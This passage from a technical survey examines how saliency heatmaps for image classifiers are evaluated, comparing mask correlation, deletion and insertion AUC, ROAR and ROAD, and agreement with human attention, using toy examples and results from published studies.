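
A low score may come from a good explainer that has exposed a shortcut, from a bad explainer applied to a good model, or from a bad explainer applied to a bad model. A high score may come from a good explainer applied to a model that uses the object, or from a bad explainer that highlights the object when the model uses something else.

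Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores lower when compared with a box drawn around the car.

Both assumptions need justification. For real images, there is often reason to doubt that the model uses only the mask. Akter and colleagues note that in the brain-scan collection with the radiologists' outlines, earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour, including cues from the anatomy and the choice of slice. We also can't assume that a heatmap is faithful, because establishing that takes an experiment on the model.

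A single high score is also not enough to conclude both that the explainer works and that the model looks at the defect. That argument is circular, because each conclusion assumes the other.

### A model that depends on one corner pixel

Suppose all the pixels in the previous section's 4 by 4 image are white, and the model's confidence is 1 when the top right corner is white and 0 when it is black. The other fifteen pixels have no effect. The corner is outside the mask, and the heatmap ranks it last of the sixteen pixels. The heatmap is therefore badly wrong about this model, but its correlation with the mask is still 0.564, three-quarters of the maximum.

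If we now turn the pixels black one at a time, starting with the one the heatmap ranks highest, the confidence stays at 1 for fifteen removals and falls to 0 at the sixteenth. If we plot confidence against the share of pixels removed and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve, called the deletion AUC, is 15.5/16 ≈ 0.97. Lower is better, and this is the worst score any ranking could get here.

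A second heatmap has a 1 at the corner and 0 everywhere else. The confidence falls to 0 when the corner pixel is removed first, so the deletion AUC is 0.5/16 = 0.03, the best possible. But the heatmap's only bright pixel is outside the mask, so its correlation with the mask is negative, at −0.149.

| Heatmap | Mask correlation (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the corner last | 0.564 | 0.97 |
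| Marks only the corner | −0.149 | 0.03 |

So the mask correlation is higher for the heatmap that is wrong about the model. If we replace the model with one that depends only on the masked pixel ranked 16, the first heatmap still has a mask correlation of 0.564, but its deletion AUC drops from 0.97 to 0.03. The deletion AUC can change because it is calculated by running the model.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

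A causal test changes the input and records what happens to the output. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion AUC as causal measures, building on earlier experiments that altered pixels in order of importance.

The deletion procedure is:

1. Run the model on the image, and record the probability of the class to be explained.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels that remain, a fixed number at a time, to zero.
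3. Run the model again, and record the probability of the same class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is zero.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

Insertion runs the other way:

1. Blur the image heavily, run the model, and record the probability of the class.
2. Restore the highest-ranked pixels that are still blurred to their original values, a fixed number at a time.
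3. Run the model again, and record the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is back.
5. Take the area under the curve. Higher is better here, because a good ranking restores the important pixels early.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both as averages. Let $x$ be the image, $b$ the image that supplies the fill, $f_c$ the probability of class $c$, and $T_k$ an array with a 1 for each of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and a 0 for the rest. Then

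$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c\big(x\odot(1-T_k) + b\odot T_k\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays pixel by pixel. Exchanging $x$ and $b$ gives the insertion AUC. (This version leaves out the starting point, so the two heatmaps in the corner example get 0.94 and 0 instead of 0.97 and 0.03. For an image with thousands of pixels the difference is negligible.)

Scores on real images are much closer together than in the corner example. Petsiuk and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photos. The average deletion AUC was 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and the average insertion AUC was 0.727 for RISE and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

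Like the mask correlation, deletion and insertion AUC depend only on the order of the pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) supplements them with the correlation between each region's heatmap value and the change in the class score when that region is masked or unblurred. On bird photographs, six kinds of heatmap for a ResNet-50 had correlations between 0.31 and 0.57 for masking, but between −0.12 and −0.04 for unblurring. So a region that is twice as bright as another doesn't reliably have twice the effect on the score.

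### Erasing the labelled region

A more direct test of whether the model uses the labelled region is to fill every pixel inside the mask, run the model again, and record how far the probability of the class falls. This test doesn't need a heatmap, but it does need a control, because erasing any part of an image may lower the probability. For models that answer questions about pictures, *AnswerMap* (2026) erases the region that a heatmap highlights, counts how often the answer changes, and compares this with erasing a random region of the same size. The same control works when the region comes from a mask, though ideally the random region should also have the same shape.

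In the corner example, erasing the four masked pixels leaves the confidence at 1. Four pixels chosen at random include the corner a quarter of the time, so erasing them lowers the confidence by 0.25 on average. The labelled region therefore matters less to this model than four random pixels do on average, which the mask correlation of 0.564 does not show.

It also helps to run the reverse test, which fills everything *outside* the mask. Erasing the region tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and keeping only the region tests whether it is sufficient. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same two tests in earlier work on rationales, the parts of an input selected as the explanation for a prediction. In the corner example, keeping only the region drops the confidence to 0, so the region is neither necessary nor sufficient.

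Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the mask together with a heatmap to study segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. They take the fifth of the pixels inside the mask that rank highest in the heatmap, fill them with an average value, and measure how far the network's mean confidence over the mask falls. Then they do the same with the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels outside. A large effect from outside suggests that the network relies on the surroundings. However, the two areas can differ greatly in size, which makes the effects hard to compare. If the mask covers a tenth of the image, a fifth of the outside is nine times as many pixels as a fifth of the inside.

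If erasing the region causes a large fall in confidence, something in the region matters. This result doesn't identify which pixels matter or establish whether any particular heatmap is faithful, so erasing the region does not replace deletion and insertion.

### The fill, and images the model has never met

Each of these tests has to replace the removed pixels with something. Suppose the fill in the corner example were white instead of black. "Removing" pixels that are already white would change nothing, so both heatmaps would have a deletion AUC of 1. The model would depend on the corner as much as before, but this intervention wouldn't alter the corner.

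Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for their insertion and deletion tests. When insertion starts from a blank canvas, the first patch of pixels has a sharp outline, and the classifier may predict "balloon" if the patch is oval. They reduce this risk by starting from a blurred image. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant because blurring a small region removes too little, and a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

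No fill avoids both problems. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the fill strongly affects how explainers rank, and concludes that the fills that remove the most information are those that don't depend on the image. But these fills also tend to produce images unlike the ones the model learned from. Wafer maps are an exception for region erasure, because replacing every failing die with a passing one gives an ordinary picture of a wafer without defects.

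Transformers pass information between image patches, so one can remove a patch by blocking its connections instead of filling it with substitute pixels. This technique is called attention masking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, recommends it and notes that it isn't yet common in medical imaging.

Classifiers are rarely shown half-blackened photographs. Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of 500 ordinary bird photographs with its representations of 100 photographs during a deletion test. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from the ordinary ones. Representations of blurred images were closer to the ordinary ones, probably because blurring preserves the coarse structure.

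In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for accuracy by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53% accuracy. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to use images like these.

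If the model's confidence falls when someone paints a black square over the beak, that is a fact about the model, even though the edited image is unfamiliar. But the drop doesn't prove that the model relied on the beak in the original photograph, because the black square itself may have changed the answer.

Confidence that stays high after an image is altered can also mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion don't check whether the model scores the altered image through the same internal pathway as the original. It reports that entirely black images can produce high confidence.

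An explainer can also exploit these weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. They warn that ranking individual pixels during training would lead the network to find fine-grained patterns that disrupt the particular model, so they rank squares between 8 and 32 pixels wide and penalise isolated bright pixels. A very good deletion AUC may therefore mean that the heatmap marks the model's evidence, or only that deleting pixels in the heatmap's order breaks the model.

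### Pixels that back each other up

Deletion and insertion can give conflicting results even when the fill is perfect. This can happen, for example, when a model depends on two pixels of the 4 by 4 image and a heatmap ranks one of them first and the other last.

| The model is confident when | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the two pixels is white | 0.97 (worst possible) | 0.97 (best possible) |
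| both pixels are white | 0.03 (best possible) | 0.03 (worst possible) |

Suppose a model uses two pixels and a heatmap marks only one of them. If either pixel is enough, removing the marked one has no effect because the other remains, while adding it to a black image restores full confidence. If the model needs both, removing the marked pixel lowers its confidence, and adding that pixel alone to a black image doesn't restore it. The heatmap is half right about both models, but for each model it looks excellent on one test and terrible on the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for similar reasons that choosing a criterion is not a neutral decision about measurement.

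Region erasure has the same problem. A small drop in confidence shows that the model can do without the region, at least with this fill, but not that it makes no use of it. Suppose a classifier can recognise a cow from either the cow itself or the grass. Erasing either one alone changes nothing, but that doesn't mean the model ignores it. Keeping only the cow would show that the cow is enough.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, so when one is altered, the others still supply similar information. This redundancy is a particular problem for tests that alter one pixel at a time. Tomsett and colleagues examined one such test, which correlates a pixel's value on the heatmap with the fall in confidence when only that pixel changes. The average correlation was close to zero for every explainer they tried, perhaps partly because of this redundancy.

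### Do the tests rank explainers consistently?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different examiners would rank the same people in the same order. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and made heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four explainers and the edge detector. Then they replaced up to 100 pixels per image with either the average colour or random colours, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels.

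The ranking of the explainers depended on these choices. When the highest-ranked pixels were altered first, gradient times input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value) did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, did best with random colours. Starting with the lowest-ranked pixels reversed the order, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst.

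Part of the explanation is that painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast without removing it, so a map of edges scores poorly when its top-ranked pixels are painted over first. The same map gives low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, which contain little information, so it scores well when its bottom-ranked pixels are painted over first. An edge detector that doesn't use the model at all can therefore score highest.

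Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement between images. It is 1 when every image puts the explainers in the same order and 0 when the orders agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had raised the value by consistently ranking last. With random colours, no value exceeded 0.28.

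These results come from one network and one collection of small images, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such tests *can* be unreliable, not that they always are. The low alpha could also arise without any fault in the test, because a perfect test would rank explainers differently on different images if one were more faithful on frogs and another on ships. Even so, the low values show that an explainer's average score does little to predict how faithful its heatmap will be on the next image. The reversal between the two orders of removal is harder to explain without faulting the test, although an explainer could in principle be good at finding the important pixels and bad at finding the unimportant ones.

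### Retraining the model on altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar images. They made a heatmap for every training and test image, then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour. For each setting, they trained five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Since the new networks were trained on altered images, the alteration alone should no longer reduce their accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably carried information about the class.

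On three large photo collections, simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than removing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random removal.

But ROAR avoids unfamiliar images by training a new network, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that this network is not the one the heatmap explains. Suppose that in the training data for the corner example, every image of the class has both a white corner and a clump in the middle, and the original model learned only the corner. A heatmap that marks only the corner is then correct. When ROAR blackens the corner in every image, the new network learns the clump instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct heatmap gets a bad score.

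The ROAR paper's demonstration of its method can be read in two ways. It used a linear model and data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. The features were removed in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. The paper presents this as evidence for retraining.

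However, all 16 features also shared strong noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it (statisticians call such features suppressor variables). The fitted model probably depended on them. If so, both results were correct, but only the test without retraining measured faithfulness, because it showed which features that model depended on. ROAR showed which features contained information about the label.

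### Filling the holes less visibly

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified another flaw in ROAR, which is that the holes left by removal can themselves reveal the class. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good heatmap highlights the object, so removal leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can learn to answer with the side of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the good heatmap look bad.

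In symbols, let $C$ be the class, $R$ the pattern of removed pixels, $x'$ the image after filling, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid R) + I(C;R) - I(C;R\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third is the information the shape would add beyond what the filled image already provides. With a uniform grey fill, the holes are visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the shape counts toward the left side.

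The removal patterns leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the removal patterns for CIFAR-10, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The ROAD test, short for "remove and debias", makes the holes left by removed pixels hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together, and then adds a little noise. ROAD skips the retraining.

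With a uniform fill and retraining, eight explainers were ranked twice, once with the most important pixels removed first and once with the least important removed first. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.01, which the new fill raised to 0.61. The new fill also meant that retraining no longer made much difference. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one explainer from more than an hour to about half a minute. ROAD also keeps the original model, so it avoids the main objection to ROAR.

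A bias that affects every version of a test would make the versions agree, so more consistent results are not necessarily more correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports such a bias. Blurring the heatmaps before running the tests improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The blur can't have added information about the model, because it is a fixed operation that uses neither the model nor the image.

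They also prove that a heatmap can improve its ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. For example, an image might have two pixels, each black or white at random, with the colour of the left pixel as its label. The explainer marks whichever pixel matters more to the model. If we replace its output with a heatmap that always marks the left pixel, the new heatmap contains no information about the model. The average score still improves, because removing the left pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

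The blurring result alone is weak evidence, because smoothing a noisy measurement often gives a better estimate even though it discards information. A simpler experiment in the same paper is more damaging to ROAR. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from bird photographs, either scattered at random or in one randomly placed rectangle, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation. Accuracy differs because scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a solid block can hide the whole bird.

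Song and colleagues advise against ranking explainers by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, and suggest also reporting how smooth each explainer's heatmaps are. They don't recommend abandoning either test. Smoothness may also account for some of the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered more widely over the image.

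## Studies that compare heatmaps only with labels or human attention

Some studies take heatmaps from a finished model and compare them with what people marked or looked at, without altering the image or the model. Rank correlation suits this work because human data often come as a graded map with no natural threshold. (If both maps are graded, the ceiling set by mask size doesn't apply.)

### Human attention in visual question answering

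Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied networks that answer written questions about photographs. Each network has an attention layer that gives each part of the picture a weight before the network answers, and these weights serve as the heatmap.

The VQA-HAT dataset was collected to find out where people look when they answer questions about pictures. Online workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. They used the mouse to sharpen as few parts of the picture as possible while still letting someone else answer the question from the result. For one picture, people sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and the racket when asked which game was being played. The dataset covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of question and picture.

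In a pilot, a second group of people answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7% right, against 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions were nearly sufficient for a person to answer. This is an intervention on people, much like an insertion test. Das and colleagues didn't run the equivalent test on the networks.

They shrank every map to 14 by 14 cells and computed Spearman's correlation over the 196 cells. They chose ranks because a single setting in the network can make attention weights more peaked or more spread out without changing their order.

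| Map compared with the human maps | All validation pairs | Only human maps that avoid the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | not reported |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.458 | 0 or below, by construction |
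| Judd saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The Judd model predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds. It receives neither the question nor anything from the network, yet it scores almost twice as high for agreement with human attention as the network's own attention weights. Agreement with people therefore does not measure how well a heatmap explains the network.

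Das and colleagues concluded more modestly that the networks don't seem to look where people look. Even this conclusion assumes that attention weights show where a network "looks". They also noticed that the more accurate network's attention matched people's slightly better, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

The way Das and colleagues broke ties lowers all these numbers. Human maps contain large areas that nobody sharpened, so many cells are tied. Das and colleagues added noise of about $10^{-14}$, which puts the tied cells in a random order that no heatmap can predict. If a share $z$ of the cells is unsharpened, the highest average correlation any heatmap can reach is $1 - z^3$, which is 0.875 for half of the picture and 0.66 for 70%.

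### Centre bias

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, and the subject is also what question writers tend to ask about. This centre bias explains how a plain blob can score 0.458. It probably also explains much of the Judd model's score, since the model's maps have a correlation of 0.877 with the blob.

To remove the bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the blob. The Judd model's correlation then fell below zero, while the question-level attention map kept a small positive correlation (last column of the table). Das and colleagues found this promising for the networks.

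But the filter keeps only the cases where people looked away from the middle, so it penalises any map that leans towards the centre, even one that usually does so for good reason. A partial correlation is less strict, because it keeps every picture and measures how well two maps agree beyond what the blob predicts for both. A rough calculation from the three averages above (0.497, 0.458 and 0.877) gives the Judd model a partial correlation of about 0.22. Whether the attention maps beat that depends on how closely they follow the blob, which Das and colleagues don't report.

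Centre bias affects masks as well as human attention. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested explainers for a video classifier on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects. It included a control heatmap that is always brightest in the middle of the frame. The pointing score is the share of frames in which the heatmap's brightest point lies in a box, and the overlap score is the IoU between the brightest quarter of the heatmap and the boxes.

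| Map | Pointing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Centre control | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The centre control matches or beats two real explainers on both scores, and READ beats it on overlap by only 0.01. The random map also does well, because the boxes cover about half of the frame. Without the control, a reader might think 0.70 is a respectable result. On the same dataset, Trędowicz and colleagues ranked patches within each frame and subtracted deletion AUC from insertion AUC. The control scored 0.10 on this measure, well behind integrated gradients at 0.21 and Layer-CAM at 0.28.

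### Eye movements and the human upper bound

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) used a stronger statistical design. They tracked the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the "Describe" task, 22 participants described the scene. In the "Social" task, 27 participants chose someone in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to.

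They trained four captioning models on the same data, pairing each of two image encoders (a convolutional network, CNN, and a vision transformer, ViT) with each of two text decoders (an LSTM, an older design that reads and writes one word at a time, and a transformer). They correlated each model's attention map with each participant's eye-fixation map at 256 by 256 pixels, then averaged the correlations.

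They also correlated the participants' maps with one another and used the average correlation, 0.272 for Social and 0.248 for Describe, as a human upper bound. The percentages in this table are shares of that bound. Christian and colleagues recalculated the bound for the columns that control for the centre.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre controlled | Describe, centre controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
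| CNN + LSTM | 0.241 (89%) | 0.222 (89%) | 0.161 (68%) | 0.109 (54%) |
| ViT + LSTM | 0.221 (81%) | 0.206 (83%) | 0.157 (66%) | 0.128 (63%) |
| CNN + transformer | 0.201 (74%) | 0.152 (61%) | 0.128 (54%) | 0.098 (48%) |
| ViT + transformer | 0.155 (57%) | 0.118 (48%) | 0.122 (52%) | 0.072 (36%) |
| Average fixations on the other 199 photographs | 0.203 (74%) | 0.233 (94%) | −0.005 (−2%) | −0.005 (−3%) |
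| Outlines of the people in the picture | 0.266 (98%) | 0.200 (80%) | 0.218 (92%) | 0.147 (72%) |

To test the differences between models, Christian and colleagues took one difference per photograph, flipped the signs at random 10,000 times, and corrected for multiple comparisons. This treats the image as the unit, as it should. The LSTM models agreed with people better than the transformer models did, by 0.70 to 1.18 standard deviations of the per-image differences, and the chance of so large a gap by luck was below 0.001. The finding is solid as a statement about agreement. (It doesn't show that the decoder's design is the cause, because the two kinds of decoder also differ in size and depth.)

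But a map built from other photographs scores higher than all four models on the Describe task. After controlling for this map, every model still has some agreement specific to the image, though much less than the raw scores suggest. The control also reverses the ranking of the two LSTM models on that task.

The LSTM models' maps are also nearly uniform. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the 196 patches, while the LSTM models spread their attention over about 195. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so tiny differences between patches were enough to give the LSTM models the highest scores of the four models. Blurring the maps raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the bound, without changing the models' ranking.

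The agreement between two people is too low to be a true "upper bound". Each person's eye movements are partly idiosyncratic, so two people differ from each other more than either differs from the average. If each map were a shared pattern plus independent personal variation, a map of the shared pattern alone would correlate with each person's map at roughly the square root of the correlation between people, or about 0.52 for the Social task. The best model's 0.241 would be 46% of that value, compared with 89% of the agreement between two people.

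The bound is still useful because a raw correlation means little without one. A correlation of about 0.25 is close to the agreement between people in this experiment, but only about 40% of the agreement in VQA-HAT, which is 0.623. This experiment recorded individual glances on a fine grid, while VQA-HAT recorded where people chose to sharpen the image on a coarse one.

### Expert masks on heart recordings

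Expert masks use yes-or-no labels, so the mask correlation applies again. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) worked with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's voltage through 12 leads. The heatmap scores each moment of the recording instead of each pixel. CineECG turns the same signals into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart.

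They trained a network to classify 12-lead recordings as normal or abnormal, and it was right 83% of the time. Two experts then reviewed 20 further cases, half of them normal, without seeing the recorded diagnosis or the network's answer. The experts marked the stretches that mattered to their own diagnosis, separately for the ECG and the CineECG path, and these became the masks.

Dobiczek and colleagues compared heatmaps on the 12-lead signal with the same scores summed over the leads and projected onto the CineECG path. They reported rank correlation and the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between heatmap and mask divided by the sum of their sizes.

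| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | Dice, with 95% interval | Rank correlation, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| On the 12-lead signal | 0.47 (0.44 to 0.52) | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.23) |
| Projected from the 12 leads onto CineECG | 0.56 (0.51 to 0.62) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.29) |
| From a network trained on CineECG itself | 0.49 (0.43 to 0.56) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.12) |

They conclude that the projection improves agreement with the experts. The Dice scores give some support for this, but 20 cases are too few to distinguish the rank correlations of the first two rows. They also chose the explainer, how to process its values and the Dice threshold to maximize the Dice score on these same cases, so new cases would probably give lower figures.

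The thresholds searched included zero, which keeps the whole recording, so the best Dice score can hardly fall below the score for marking everything. If the experts marked 39% of a recording, marking all of it would already give 0.56. The network trained on CineECG has a Dice score near 0.5 although its rank correlation is indistinguishable from chance, so a score at that level may mean little. With 39% of the recording marked, a rank correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a mask AUC of about 0.63, which is only modestly better than chance.

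With the same network, explainer and masks, changing how the heatmap scores were processed could reverse the sign of the rank correlation. For the projected heatmap, rescaling the signed scores gave a correlation of 0.22, keeping only positive scores gave 0.17, and taking absolute values gave −0.07. The IoU stayed between 0.36 and 0.40.

Agreement with the experts was, if anything, higher where the network's diagnosis differed from the established one (Dice 0.57) than where the two matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the heatmap highlights the right part of the heartbeat even when the network then mislabels it. Another possibility is that heatmaps and experts both tend to mark the tall, sharp waves of a heartbeat, regardless of how the network uses them. Dobiczek and colleagues themselves note that the heatmaps highlight such waves more than long, shallow ones. A control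 that marks the same stretch of every heartbeat, like the centre control for video, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### The mask and the metric can decide the winner

Everything so far takes the mask as given. Karagoz and colleagues made four masks from each object: the filled region, its outline, its bounding box and a small marker at a central point. They scored four explainers with IoU, the pointing game, mass accuracy and a distance between heatmap and mask, once on the full range of brightness and once after keeping only the brightest 10% of pixels. To combine the metrics, they expressed each explainer's score as its distance from the average of the four. These were the winners for drawings of simple shapes:

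| Mask | Winner on full brightness | Winner on the brightest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Bounding box | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Outline | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Point | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |

Three explainers can each come first on the same shapes, depending on how the mask is drawn and whether a threshold is applied. On brain scans, only the threshold changed which explainer came first. Guided Grad-CAM led with all four masks at full brightness, and Grad-CAM led with all four on the brightest 10%. On three-dimensional shapes with region masks, integrated gradients dropped from first place to third.

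The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. With bounding boxes around the drawn shapes, Grad-CAM was far ahead of the other methods on IoU at full brightness. On the version of the pointing game that uses all the brightness values, it was slightly below average and scored lower than Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces broad blobs, which can fill a box well even if they peak outside the object.

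Rank correlation needs no threshold, but it still depends on the mask. An outline mask sets pixels inside the object to 0, so a heatmap that fills the object evenly scores lower than one that traces its edge, even if the network uses the whole object. Anyone who claims that one explainer localises better than another should therefore specify the mask and the metric, and the claim is more convincing if it also holds with a different mask or metric.

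### The case for agreement with people

The most practical argument for these comparisons is that they scale to large datasets, and it doesn't require agreement to prove faithfulness. A person can inspect a few dozen heatmaps but not a few hundred thousand, so *Shared Interest* (2021) compares heatmaps with human annotations automatically. This lets a developer survey a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and see where it departs from human expectations. Karagoz and colleagues likewise call alignment a scalable proxy for coherence with expert annotations, and add that a high score doesn't establish faithfulness.

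*ExSum* (2022) defends these scores on different grounds. It grants that they measure plausibility, and that a correct explanation of a strange model *should* agree poorly with people. But it argues that people also have to understand an explanation, which is presumably easier when it matches their expectations. If two explainers are equally correct, the one with better alignment may therefore be preferable. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only after someone has established by other means that the two are equally correct.

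Agreement with human attention is also less closely linked to people's understanding of a heatmap than it may seem. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) gradually uncovered 102 photographs, starting with the pixels a heatmap ranked highest, and asked people to name the object. The heatmaps came from three methods applied to a ResNet-50 or a network built on one, and from ClickMe, a game in which people reveal the parts they consider informative. Rank correlations with the ClickMe maps were weakly positive for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They were often zero or slightly negative for occlusion and for ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples.

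Yet people recognised the object in 81% of rounds with the ClickMe maps, 84% with relevance propagation, 75% with occlusion and 88% with ProtoPNet (which revealed more of the picture). A heatmap can evidently differ from human choices about where to look and still show people enough to recognise the object.

The most ambitious argument is that agreement can measure whether a *model* reasons as people do. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained two networks to read handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. The colour identified the digit in one network's training images and was random in the other's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on test images where the colour matched the digit. But the brightest pixel of a simple gradient heatmap fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, and in only 4.8% for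 the network trained with matching colours. When Bang and colleagues randomised the colours in the test images, the accuracy of the network trained with matching colours fell to 46%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

Bang and colleagues used IoU and the pointing game, but the same logic applies to rank correlation. The explainer, images and masks were the same for both networks, so the difference in scores had to come from the networks. Comparing models is therefore more informative than a single score, provided the explainer responds to the model, which an edge detector does not. The mask also has to separate the shortcut from the proper evidence, so they put the colour outside the digit. If they had coloured the digit itself, a network that used only the colour could have scored perfectly.

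This use treats the score as a screening test, in which a low score is a reason to investigate. The investigation can also find nothing wrong with the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an explainer for vision-language models, reports cases where a model answered a question correctly even though its heatmap correlated negatively with human attention. In one case, people looked at the players, while the heatmap marked the surface and lines of the court, which are also good clues to which sport is being played. To find out whether the model used these clues, someone would have to paint over them in the image and ask the same question again.

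## Studies that score the same heatmaps by mask and by intervention

Several studies from 2026 score the same heatmaps against masks and with deletion and insertion tests. Heatmaps that score well against masks sometimes also score well on deletion, but this depends on the dataset, the mask metric and what replaces the deleted pixels.

### Four kinds of network on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the wafer maps, three times each from different random starting points. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet18 (with an added attention module) and DenseNet121, and two were transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. They made the heatmaps with attention rollout for ViT-Tiny and with Grad-CAM for the other three. They ran each trained network on 198 test wafers, 22 from each class, which gave 594 heatmaps per kind of network. The deletion test set pixels to zero over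 20 steps and tracked the network's score for the class it had predicted.

| Network and explainer | Mask correlation (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.318 | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.042 | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.037 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.015 | 0.525 | 0.511 |

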